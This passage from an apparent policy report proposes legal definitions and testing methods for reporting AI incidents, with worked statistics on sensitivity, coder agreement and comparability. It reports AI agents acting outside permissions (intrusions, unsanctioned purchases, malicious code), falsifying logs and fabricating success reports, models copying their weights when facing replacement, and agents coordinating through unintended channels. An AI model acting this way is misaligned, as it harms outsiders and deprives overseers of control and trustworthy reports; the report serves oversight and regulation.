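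The first two rows give the researchers' own classifications, and the last two apply the frameworks to a case they did not discuss. The frameworks conflict mainly over small events. A rule based on the Playbook would ignore the deletion, while one based on the indicators would record it. The indicators are the better starting point for early warning, and the Playbook's grades can describe how bad an event was.

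Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a developer write a structured argument that its system poses no unacceptable threat to national security, then report within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in it. Because this rule doesn't list behaviours, it could cover ones that nobody had foreseen. But companies that made different claims would report different events, and a company that claimed less would have less to report. The rule would work better as an addition to common criteria than as a replacement for them.

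### Autonomy: acting outside permissions

Whether a particular action exceeded the agent's permissions is a more useful criterion than how long the agent ran unsupervised. People use agents because they act alone, so a criterion based on duration would cover most ordinary work. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incidents using the permission criterion. It classifies any action aimed at a resource outside the permitted set as an out-of-scope attempt, "regardless of intent".

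The difficulty is that operators seldom write permissions down in full. AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. AISI calls these actions unsanctioned, but a developer in its position could argue that the agents had only used the access they had. A draft can settle that point:

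> An agent acts outside its permissions if neither its written task and access rules nor a person's specific approval covered, at the time, the system, account, person or data it acted on. Being technically able to do something does not make it permitted. If the written rules don't address an action, it counts as outside the agent's permissions unless those affected had agreed to it, either individually or by offering a public service whose terms the agent met.

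Stix and colleagues describe a clear case. A user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking. The harm was trivial, so the developer would only add the event to its quarterly summary.

A borderline case is the AISI agent that left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Anyone can post on GitHub, and AISI had allowed internet access, so whether the case meets the criterion depends on GitHub's terms. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms. The criterion excludes an agent that works overnight and rewrites hundreds of files in a folder assigned to it, even if it does the job badly.

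Drafters also have to decide whether to count events in which an attacker steers the agent. The federal practices of October 2026 exclude such events from their "control incidents", while Ezell and colleagues treat hidden instructions as one possible cause of an incident. They discuss a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. If the law excluded these events, a developer would have to find out who was steering the agent before it knew whether to report. It would be simpler to count them and record outside direction as a cause, so that analysts can separate them from other incidents later.

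The criterion covers attempts as well as successes. Bouke explains the difference with a simple product:

chance of an outside effect = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt gets through

In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another, 23 of 25 runs (92%) included an attempt, but only 3 (12%) had an effect. Anyone who counted only effects would think the agent in the second study was much better behaved, although it tried more often and was mostly blocked. A developer could also lower its count of effects by tightening its network restrictions, without changing how its agents behave. Bouke found that published incident reports do not give the number of blocked attempts before the one that succeeded, so a reporting form should include a field for it.

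### Deception: false reports and altered records

Definitions of deception differ mainly in what they require besides a false belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) quotes one in which the deceiver "intentionally causes" the other party's decision or action. It also offers a version for algorithms that replaces intent with a test of whether the algorithm itself operates as though the false statement were true. *AI Deception* (2025) also leaves out intent, but requires that the false belief benefit the system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues require the production of false beliefs to be "systematic", which could exclude a single serious act.

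Requiring proof of intent would make a reporting clause nearly unusable. Investigators infer a person's intent from motives, past conduct and testimony. For a model, they mainly have its written reasoning, and Ezell and colleagues note that this does not always match the process behind its actions. AISI reviewed every run but could not be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A developer could respond to almost any inquiry by saying its model has no intentions, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. If regulators relied on incriminating sentences in the reasoning instead, they would favour developers whose models write less down.

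A definition of deception that drops intent without replacing it becomes too broad. Language models get dates, quotations and sums wrong every day, and each error can leave somebody with a false belief. A developer with millions of users would therefore have far too many "deceptions" to report.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids both problems by comparing an agent's report with what it had already seen and done. It tests nine models on tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, with 477 variants that put the agent under some pressure, such as a usage limit. In one task, the user wants to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file is unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created its own text file under the original file name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored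 higher on task completion.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deception:

- **Falsification:** the agent makes an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
- **Concealment:** it leaves out an important fact it already had, in a report that implies completeness or should have disclosed the fact.
- **Equivocation:** it uses evasive wording about a problem it had already observed.

The method depends on when the agent learns something. If an agent runs code at one step, the evaluator treats the agent as knowing the result only from the next step. An agent that fails and admits the failure does not count as deceptive.

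This scheme needs to be somewhat stricter for legal use. Falsification requires only that the record contradict the claim, so a careless guess could qualify. A law should apply the timing rule to all three kinds. The benchmark's judge is also an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which votes three times on each case and is one of the nine models tested. Agreement among its votes is weak evidence that two human officials would agree.

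A draft on these lines might read:

> A model commits a deceptive act when it gives its developer, operator or user a false account of its actions, results or permissions. It also commits one when it creates, changes or deletes a record they could rely on, if doing so produces such an account. An account is false if it contradicts or omits something important that the model had already received or done. A regulator need not prove intent. Failures that the model discloses do not count, nor do errors that it corrects before anyone relies on them.

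The cabinet label clearly counts. The logs that OpenAI's agents falsified in July would also count, and nobody would have to decide whether the agents meant to fool the scorer or the staff, because both could have relied on the logs.

The database agent's statement that nobody could restore the data is borderline. It was deceptive if the agent's logs show that it had already read about a working backup, but a damaging mistake if the agent had no information either way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues go further, saying that the agent was trying to prevent human intervention, but the draft doesn't require establishing this. A chatbot that gives a student the wrong date for a battle is excluded because the answer is not about the model's own actions, results or permissions.

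Many minor events would still qualify. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its email quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Developers would put such cases in the quarterly summary unless the false account concerned safeguards, monitoring or an action outside the agent's permissions.

### Self-exfiltration: what moved, and who moved it

California's definition and the EU code both cover exfiltration of model weights, but each groups theft by outsiders with copying by the model. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat self-copying as a form of self-preservation, which ties an observable act to a motive. A model that copied its weights to a faster server to finish a task would create much the same danger without trying to preserve itself.

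The evidence so far comes from laboratories. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which several models, including Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1, sometimes copied their weights to external servers when they had reason to expect that they would be replaced. Testers can use a dummy file in place of real weights, so these results show what a model may do, but not that any weights escaped.

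The law should require a developer to say which of these things happened:

| Event | What happened | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The model tried to copy its weights, but none reached the destination | A refused or failed transfer |
| Partial copy | Some of the files needed to run the model arrived | Transfer records for only some of the files |
| Completed copy | All the files needed to run the model arrived | Matching files at the destination, or transfer records for all of them |
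| Theft by outsiders | A person directed the copying, even if an agent carried it out | Instructions or an account traced to that person |
| Breakout without weights | The agent acted outside its environment or permissions, but did not try to copy weights | No request for the weight files and no transfer of them |

File sizes often help distinguish a partial copy from a complete one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about 1,000 gigabytes. A transfer of 3 gigabytes could contain at most 0.3% of those files in their original form. The developer should still report it, because a small transfer may be the first of many.

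> Self-exfiltration occurs when a model, without direction from a person, copies or attempts to copy any part of its own weights to a place its developer has not authorised. The developer must report whether it was an attempt, a partial copy or a complete copy. Copying that a person directed is theft, and the developer must report it separately.

A clear example would be an agent with access to its developer's storage copying a full set of its weights to a rented server without being told to. This example is hypothetical because no public case outside a laboratory meets the criterion. It is less clear how to treat an agent that copies its weights to an unapproved machine inside the developer's own network. The criterion covers this case, but the developer can probably delete the copy, so the incident report should give the copy's location. The criterion excludes an agent that moves weights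 to an approved backup on an engineer's instructions.

### Suspected, probable and confirmed events

Bouke grades evidence as High if the auditor read the original report in full, Medium if the auditor could read it only in part or through a source that quotes it, and Low if only press or blog coverage exists. These grades are useful for research, but they measure access to documents, so a developer's own report gets the top grade when read in full, even if the developer misread its logs. Tiers for incident reports, like those for diseases, should show how well the evidence supports each part of the criterion.

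| Tier | Outside permissions | Deception | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspected:** a credible sign that nobody has fully checked | An alert about unexpected traffic, or a complaint from outside | An agent's report that conflicts with another record | An unexplained request for the weight files |
| **Probable:** evidence for every part, but only from records the agent could have changed, or with a gap in the link to the agent | The agent's log shows the action, and its task did not cover it | The agent's log shows that it already had the contrary fact | The agent's log shows the copying, but nobody has checked the network or the destination |
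| **Confirmed:** records outside the agent's reach support the essential facts | The victim's server logs match the agent's run | A separate tool log contradicts the agent's report | Independent storage or network records show the transfer or its refusal |

The AISI case could have moved through all three tiers quickly. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, which would have made the event suspected. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real project, which would have made the event probable. The proposal was also visible on GitHub, outside AISI's own systems, which would have confirmed the action. Different parts of one event can be in different tiers. The Hugging Face breach was confirmed in July, when nobody outside OpenAI had yet examined the logs for deception.

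Investigators can also try to reproduce the behaviour. A successful reproduction shows that the model can behave this way under those conditions, which can raise a suspected event to probable. Reproduction alone should never confirm an event, because it does not show that the model did it on the day in question.

Failure to reproduce the behavior is weak evidence against it. In AISI's tests, 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%) included unsanctioned actions. At that rate, five independent reruns would include no unsanctioned actions about 31% of the time (0.79<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.31). That chance could be higher, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, which a clean rerun would not contain.

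The duty to report a serious event should begin at the suspected tier, since the developer can correct the report later.

### When the model may have altered the logs

If an agent could edit a log, investigators should treat that log as the agent's own account of events, which may be accurate but needs independent confirmation. As soon as they suspect alteration, they should preserve a copy, stop the agent from writing to the original, and compare the log with records the agent could not access, such as network logs, a cloud provider's records or the victim's logs.

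If the records disagree, that is evidence of deception, and the developer should report the deception as at least suspected. Gaps need more careful interpretation because a server crash can also lose data. A developer should not move an event to a lower tier because the relevant log is missing, or close the case based on a log that the agent could have changed. Otherwise, an agent that altered its records well would leave its developer with a cleaner history than one that altered nothing. Bouke similarly points out that concealment makes estimated rates too low because investigators record too few attempts and effects.

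Outside records are useful only if someone keeps them long enough. Bouke dates the intrusion into the Australian statistics portal to 18 June and its detection by OpenAI to 11 August, 54 days later. If test logs had been deleted after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for an initial period, and for longer when agents work in riskier settings. Because these records contain private data, Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving fuller access to investigators who need it.

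### Which agent did it

Attribution can mean identifying the company, the model version or the individual run. A first report needs to include only what the reporter knows, and the developer can add the rest later. Hugging Face described an attack by an autonomous agent before anyone had linked it to OpenAI, and a law that required a named model would have delayed that report. Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports give the exact model and system version, and that logs include timestamps and session identifiers.

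Names and accounts do not reliably identify agents. In July, OpenAI's agents chose names for themselves, and METR's investigators took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project before learning that it was part of an agent's name. In the AISI tests, several agents used the same GitHub accounts. Operators should therefore give each run an identifier that the agent cannot change, and attach it to every tool call and outgoing connection.

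Seven of Bouke's 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through a channel that nobody had meant to provide. Responsibility can be spread across many agents. METR found that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the July message board while it was active. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Blaming that agent alone would leave out most of the activity, but counting each of the roughly 700 attackers as a separate incident would make the total meaningless.

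A group can also meet a criterion that no member meets alone. One agent might alter a record and another, which never saw the original, might pass it on to the developer in a report. The draft therefore needs a rule for joint action:

> Acts by several agents count as one event if, while carrying them out, the agents exchanged information or used one another's accounts, files or results. The event meets a criterion if the acts together meet it.

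The developer should list the runs involved and describe what each one did, separating agents that took the reportable action from those that helped and those that only read messages. The list may never be complete. For example, METR's data lacked a small part of the July communication. The developer should therefore be able to report a minimum count, such as "at least 700".

It should also say how many agents were running in total. Bouke gives the chance that at least one of *N* independent agents gets out as:

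1 − (1 − *F*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Here *F* is the chance that a single agent breaks out. If *F* is 0.1%, a developer that runs ten agents has about a 1% chance of a breakout, while one that runs 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The same model could therefore look safe at one company and dangerous at another. The formula no longer holds once agents share what they find, as they did in July. This is another reason to record whether agents were in contact.

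## Testing a draft definition before adopting it

Drafters know what they meant, so they are poor judges of how other people will read their wording. Before a definition becomes law, an agency can test it on a set of events. An independent panel first judges which events ought to count as incidents. The agency then applies the old and new definitions without seeing the panel's answers, compares the results with those answers to measure the errors, revises the draft, and repeats the test.

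### Collecting events and inventing variants

An agency can start by testing a draft against the 2026 breakouts, the reports its staff have rejected and the entries in public databases. It also needs many test cases that shouldn't count as incidents, such as a break-in with an employee's stolen password or an agent that misbehaves inside a sealed test. Without these, it can't tell how many false alarms the draft would produce.

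Real events rarely fall right at the edge of a clause, so the agency should also invent variants that change one fact at a time:

| Real event | Fact changed in the variant | What the variant tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | A firewall stops them at the last step | Whether attempts count |
| Anthropic's model submits real visa applications | Its instructions allow any form that loads | How far permissions reach |
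| OpenAI's agents falsify their logs | They tell staff before anyone relies on the logs | Whether disclosed tampering counts |
| AISI's agent proposes malicious code to a public project | AISI owns the project | Whether an outsider has to be affected |

The file on each event should contain only what the developer could have known by the reporting deadline. Anyone classifying the Hugging Face intrusion today knows that logs were falsified, but this may not have been clear to anyone in the first 15 days. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest mapping who can observe each stage of an incident. A developer can't apply a clause that depends on a fact it never sees, even if the clause works well on a complete file.

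### Asking a panel which events ought to count

The panel needs a specific question, such as "Should the state have received a report of this event within 15 days?" If members are asked only whether the event was "an AI incident", one may think about legal liability and another about early warning.

The panel's answers are judgements, not a gold standard. Medicine has the same difficulty with diseases that no single test can diagnose. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which experts decided who had the disease. Of these, 83% left out key information about how the panel worked, and only 36% explained how it handled disagreements. Nearly half of the studies that gave the panel's size used just two people. Bertens and colleagues thought that panels of three or fewer seemed small, since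 researchers convene a panel because the answer is not straightforward.

If the panel votes, it should have an odd number of members. Members can judge each event alone before discussing it, so the agency can measure how much they disagreed. The agency can also have them judge a sample of the events again later, without seeing their earlier answers, to check whether they are consistent.

The panel must not see the draft, because members who have read it may repeat its logic and make it look more accurate than it is. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, the researchers divided six experts into two panels and withheld nearly all the results of the tests being evaluated. They assigned 20 patients to both panels to check whether the panels agreed. An agency could do the same with AI events. If two panels often disagree about which events should count as incidents,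 rewording the definition will not help until someone decides what it is for.

Hiding the draft does not make the panel fully independent. *Reply to Schouten et al* defends a study that tested criteria for a type of chronic pain on invented patients. It acknowledges that the experts and the criteria drew on overlapping ideas, which may have inflated the agreement between them. A panel of AI safety researchers would have much the same problem, since they read the same papers as the drafters. Including emergency managers and security staff from companies that AI agents have broken into would make the panel more independent.

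Some evidence also suggests that experts' priorities differ from the incident record. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a ranking based on incidents. Agreement was 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Only 17 risks could be compared, and incident records have gaps of their own, so this doesn't show that the experts were wrong, but it is a reason not to treat a panel's verdict as the truth.

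### Applying both texts and revising the draft

At least two coders should then apply each text to every event, without seeing the panel's verdicts or one another's answers. Ideally, different coders should handle the old and new texts, because applying one may affect how a coder reads the other. For each event that a text excludes, the coders record the clause responsible, so the drafters know what to repair.

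*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 failures in AI computing services, gives a small-scale example of testing and revising a draft before using it. Two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, settled their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then used the revised rulebook to label the incidents.

The agency should keep perhaps a third of its test events from the drafters until the final round. If drafters keep adjusting a definition to the same events, it will eventually fit them whether or not it works on others. The agency should also decide before testing what error rates it will accept, or it may be tempted to accept whatever rates the last draft achieves.

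### The stress test by Gomez and colleagues

The closest published attempt at such a test concerns a slightly different decision. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, wrote rules for deciding when an incident needs coordination between countries, and then tried them on ten real cases. From 27 candidate criteria they kept eight, which an assessor applies in order:

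1. Did an AI system play a causal role?
2. Is the incident out of scope, for example because it is military?
3. Does it need immediate escalation? It does if a model has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a dangerous model's weights have leaked, or if a system has evaded its developer's control.
4. Is it part of a pattern that should be assessed as a whole?
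5. What kind of harm has it caused, and how severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Is the harm spreading across borders?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Was it a near miss that points to weak controls elsewhere?

The outcome is "escalate" (mobilise an international response), "alert" (offer information or support) or "discard". Five cases were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded.

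| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Grok users made sexualised deepfakes, at peak about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Combined harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots from several companies contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
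| An agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if it became common |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later attacked a school | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
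| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked Russian network planted propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severe combined harm |

Gomez and colleagues also tried variants. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped to produce the ricin, the case would have moved from "discard" to immediate escalation. That is a large change for one fact to make, and the evidence for that fact would probably be in a chatbot company's records and a police file. The team suggests that such cases may need a "hold for investigation" status.

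They identify four design patterns that cause regimes to miss incidents, based on the exercise and a comparison with existing rules. Three are in their April paper, and a later workshop version adds the fourth, which concerns continuous harm.

A definition that requires confirmed harm can miss incidents. A developer whose model weights are stolen may never see the resulting harm, and people who could see it, such as doctors or police, do not know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for compulsory reporting before harm occurs. They illustrate it with the school attack, which is a weak example because their framework discards it. The 2026 breakouts, which California's harm-based clauses did not cover, support the point better.

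Judging events one at a time can understate their combined severity. The researchers estimate that a single deepfake might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them together rate 4 or 5. They propose grouping events that share a technical cause, a model behaviour or a pattern of use. But a time limit on the groups could separate related events. In the Russian case, a gap between incidents could restart the time limit and split the series, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired time window when new evidence links older events.

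A definition can include a threshold that nobody can test in time. The EU's clause on fundamental rights, for example, requires a developer to know which obligations protect those rights, what would infringe each of them, and how an infringement would show up in its data. The suggested remedy is to agree on measurable substitutes beforehand. That would help during an incident, but a substitute can stop matching the right it stands for, so developers should still have to report a clear infringement that the substitute misses.

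**Treating continuous harm as a discrete event.** OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly half a million people, show signs of serious distress such as psychosis or mania. This doesn't become an incident on any particular day. A definition that makes the condition itself reportable would require reports constantly, while one that excludes it would let the condition get worse without anyone having to report it. Gomez and colleagues would set a baseline and require a report when the rate rises above it by more than an agreed tolerance, as financial regulators do with fraud losses. This needs common definitions and continuous measurement, neither of which exists yet, so for now each developer in effect chooses its own baseline.

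The four patterns are plausible, and anyone can check most of them against the text of the laws. The ten cases add less support. The team chose them to cover different risks and difficult edge cases, so the five escalations don't show how often the rules would escalate a case in practice. The last two cases overlap, because the planted propaganda was part of the wider Russian campaign. No independent panel decided beforehand which cases should escalate, so nobody can calculate the framework's sensitivity or specificity.

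The people who wrote the rules also applied them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers. Their own paper is inconsistent about the deepfakes. Its results table gives them a combined severity of 3, but its discussion gives them 4 to 5. One passage credits the severity criterion with catching the case, while another says the case escalated because it spread across borders. Separate companies are even more likely to record the same case differently.

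The test also came before the summer's breakouts. The July intrusion looks like a system evading its developer's control, which would mean immediate escalation. But the team decided that the agent that attacked the programmer had not evaded control, partly because its developer could still intervene. OpenAI could have made the same argument about the July intrusion, so "evaded control" needs a tighter definition.

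### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agency assembles 200 events, and its panel decides that 40 of them should count as incidents. Coders then apply the old and new definitions to the events.

| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 40 that ought to count | 10 | 34 |
| Caught, of the 160 that ought not to | 2 | 26 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 85% |
| Specificity | 99% | 84% |
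| Positive predictive value | 83% | 57% |

The new text looks much better for early warning. It misses 6 serious events instead of 30, and more than half of its reports are useful. These figures are imprecise because the sample has only 40 serious events. The new text caught 34 of them, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 71% to 93%, even if the panel was right about every event.

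But one event in five should count in this test set, a far higher share than an agency would find in ordinary logs. Suppose that developers log 10,000 unusual events in a year and only 100 should count. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the new text would cover about 85 of those 100 and about 16% of the other 9,900, or 1,609 events. The agency would receive roughly 1,700 reports, and only 5% of them should count.

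The old text would produce about 149 reports, 25 of them worthwhile. The new text would catch 60 more serious events but would also produce nearly 1,500 more false alarms, about 25 for each extra event. For half its reports to be worthwhile at the same sensitivity, the new text would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

The real figure would probably be better than 5%, because testers deliberately choose hard cases and most of what developers log is easier to dismiss. The agency can check this by adding a random sample of ordinary log entries to the test and measuring specificity on those separately.

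### Staffing and two-stage reporting

If each of the 1,700 reports needed a 40-hour investigation, the agency would need about 40 full-time investigators, assuming each works 1,700 hours a year. Most would spend their time on events that should not count as incidents. An agency with five investigators would fall behind within weeks, and a serious report might sit unread.

Two-stage reporting makes the workload manageable. The developer first sends a short notice with the basic facts, and the agency asks for a full report only if the notice seems to warrant one. Suppose staff spend half an hour on each notice and pass on 95% of the events that should count and 10% of the others. About 242 cases then go to a full investigation, and a third of them should count. The work takes about six people instead of 40, and the combined sensitivity falls only from 85% to 81%.

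*Scheming in the wild* (2026) used a similar design to search posts on X for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their users had not given them. An inexpensive AI model, told to keep borderline posts, reduced 3,391,950 posts to 183,420. A stronger model scored those more strictly, and 895 reached the threshold. After merging duplicates and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents. They checked the scoring against human reviewers on 52 posts, but that check does not measure how many incidents the first model discarded.

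A reporting agency would have the same blind spot. In the invented example, the roughly 1,450 notices that staff set aside include about four serious events. A random check of 100 of those notices would have only about a 25% chance of finding any of the four. The agency should therefore keep every notice and search them all again when it learns of a new kind of incident.

### Measuring whether two coders agree

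A definition can also fail because people read it differently. Suppose two coders apply the new text to the same 200 events. Both say yes to 50 and both say no to 120. They split on the other 30, with each coder alone in saying yes to 15. They agree on 170 of the 200 events, or 85%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both of them say no most of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the chance agreement:

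κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder says yes to 65 of the 200 events, or 32.5%. By chance, both would say yes 0.325² of the time and no 0.675² of the time, which adds up to 0.561. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561), or about 0.66.

That level of agreement is weak for a rule enforced with fines, though many researchers would call it substantial. The coders disagreed on 30 events, and two companies that disagreed in the same way would treat the same conduct differently.

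Raw agreement is particularly misleading when few events qualify. Suppose two coders review 200 events. Both say yes to 2 and no to 192, and each alone says yes to 3 of the remaining 6. They agree 97% of the time, but kappa is 0.38. Kappa also depends on the mix of events. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of claims that AI agents made on Moltbook, measured agreement on a sample in which half the records were positive, compared with 5.7% of the full collection. According to the paper, these scores do not describe the full collection. An agency should report agreement separately for its hard cases and for a random sample of ordinary events.

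Published agreement scores for AI incidents vary with what the coders had to decide. In the study of computing services, a second labelling of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00). Those coders were sorting incidents by technical cause, such as infrastructure failure, and technical causes are easier to tell apart than kinds of harm.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them before the coders discussed their answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system had failed. By a common convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Agreement was lower, with a kappa of 0.58, for a flag that marked a plausible worst case when reports could not confirm whether the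 harm had fully occurred.

The two measures are not directly comparable, but the low score for the worst-case flag suggests that people may also disagree about how to apply a near-miss clause. California's condition that deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" requires an even harder judgement about harm that has not happened. A clause based on whether an agent entered another company's system should produce better agreement, though nobody appears to have published a test of one.

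High average agreement between coders can hide an unclear category. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two coders' alpha averaged 0.94 across all categories but was only 0.43 for AI recruitment. One coder had put dismissals decided by AI under recruitment, and the other under supervision of employees. One sentence in the rulebook assigning these dismissals to a category would have prevented most of that disagreement.

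AI models could do some of this coding cheaply. In *Scheming in the wild*, two human reviewers had a weighted kappa of 0.70 with each other, and the best model scored 0.77 against their consensus. The nine models tested scored 0.81 to 0.98 for consistency when they repeated the task, but a model can make the same mistake every time. An agency could use models to try many drafts quickly and leave the final round to people, who will have to apply the law.

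### Testing whether a company could relabel its way out

Companies have a reason to avoid classifying events as incidents, which coders in an ordinary test do not. The agency should therefore give the draft definition and the events it covered to a few lawyers and engineers who know the industry, and ask them to keep each event from qualifying without lying. They can describe the event differently or change the company's paperwork in advance. Coders then classify the events again. If the draft first covered 34 of 40 serious events and these changes exclude 12 of them, its sensitivity falls from 85% to 55%.

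| What the company does | Clause it exploits | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the activity a test designed to elicit hacking | Exemption for tests | End the exemption when the effects reach outsiders |
| Gives the agent permission to use any system it can reach | Acting outside permissions | Require permission from whoever controls the system |
| Calls the model a research prototype | Systems covered | Cover models in training, testing and internal use |
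| Treats one campaign as hundreds of minor events | Severity threshold | Add up the effects of connected acts |
| Blames an outside evaluator's mistake | Causal link | Require a report regardless of fault |

An exemption for tests that ends when the effects reach outsiders is hard to evade, because a new label does not change whose servers the agents entered. The permission criterion has a less obvious gap. A developer could write access rules that cover the entire internet, which would put the Hugging Face intrusion within the agent's permissions. The draft needs another sentence:

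> Permission to act on a system, account or data counts only if it comes from someone with authority over that system, account or data.

A company's reports can fall because it has gamed the definition or because the law is working as intended. If the company responds to the law by sealing its test environment properly, its agents will reach fewer outsiders and it will have less to report. The agency has to determine whether the company changed what its agents could do or only what it calls their activity. It can often tell by comparing the new label with evidence the company does not control, such as the victim's server logs.

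## Keeping incident counts comparable after a revision

After a definition is revised, the annual total may change because more events happened, because the new definition covers different events, or both. Revised case definitions made AIDS appear to double in the United States in 1993 and Lyme disease appear to rise 35-fold in Massachusetts in 2022. California's annual summaries start in January 2027, so a wider definition in 2028 would break the series after about two entries.

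### Dated versions and stored facts

If each record shows which version of the definition staff applied, analysts can tell where a series of counts breaks. To continue the series across the break, they also need the facts of each event. A record that reads "The agent entered another company's server without permission, read no customer data and hurt nobody" is more useful than one that reads "loss of control: no", because a later reviewer can apply any definition to those facts.

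A reviewer can't apply a new definition to existing records that lack the facts it depends on. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents, and marks a fact as unknown if the source does not establish it. For 390 of the records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard held, so a new definition that depended on this fact could be applied to at most 97 records.

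Old records are more useful when a definition narrows than when it widens. An agency that stops counting some kind of event can subtract it from earlier totals. If the agency adds a kind of event, such as breakouts, it has to find past cases that nobody was required to report. Its file of rejected reports will contain some of them, and developers may find others if they have kept their logs.

The best remedy is to reclassify all earlier incidents under the revised definition, if the evidence survives. In November 2024, the OECD's incident monitor switched from older machine-learning techniques to large language models for classifying news, and the OECD has since been re-annotating earlier entries with the new method. A regulator with a few hundred well-documented reports could reclassify them by hand.

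### Dual coding and the comparability ratio

An agency that can't reclassify its whole archive can classify one period's events under both definitions. This is called dual coding, and it produces a simple measure of the break:

comparability ratio = events counted under the new definition / events counted under the old one

The method comes from death statistics. Countries sort deaths by cause using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has been revised roughly every ten years since 1900. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth starting with deaths in 1999, which raised the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000.

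*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) measures the effect using death certificates from 1996 that were first coded under the ninth revision and then again under the tenth. They covered 1,852,671 deaths, 80% of the year's total. The coding software had rejected most of the remaining certificates, and staff had not yet coded them by hand. Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* describes a similar study of deaths in 1999.

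In the American study, influenza and pneumonia accounted for 72,371 deaths under the ninth revision and 50,526 under the tenth, a ratio of 0.6982. The new rules treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more illnesses. For example, if a certificate lists both heart disease and pneumonia, coders are now more likely to record heart disease as the underlying cause.

Published deaths from influenza and pneumonia then fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the preliminary comparability ratio gives 64,144, so the fall on a comparable basis was only 0.7%. CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives a final ratio of 0.6974, which is almost the same.

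The same arithmetic works for AI incidents. Suppose an agency dual-codes its 2026 events and finds 60 incidents under the old text and 90 under the new one, a ratio of 1.5. In 2027 it uses only the new text and counts 135. Dividing 135 by 1.5 gives an estimated 90 incidents under the old text, a 50% rise from 2026. Comparing 135 directly with the 60 originally published for 2026 would overstate the rise as 125%.

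Comparing 135 with the 90 incidents counted for 2026 under the new text also gives 50%, without using the ratio. The ratio is most useful for years coded under only one text. If the agency counted 40 incidents for 2025 under the old text, it can estimate that it would have counted about 60 under the new one.

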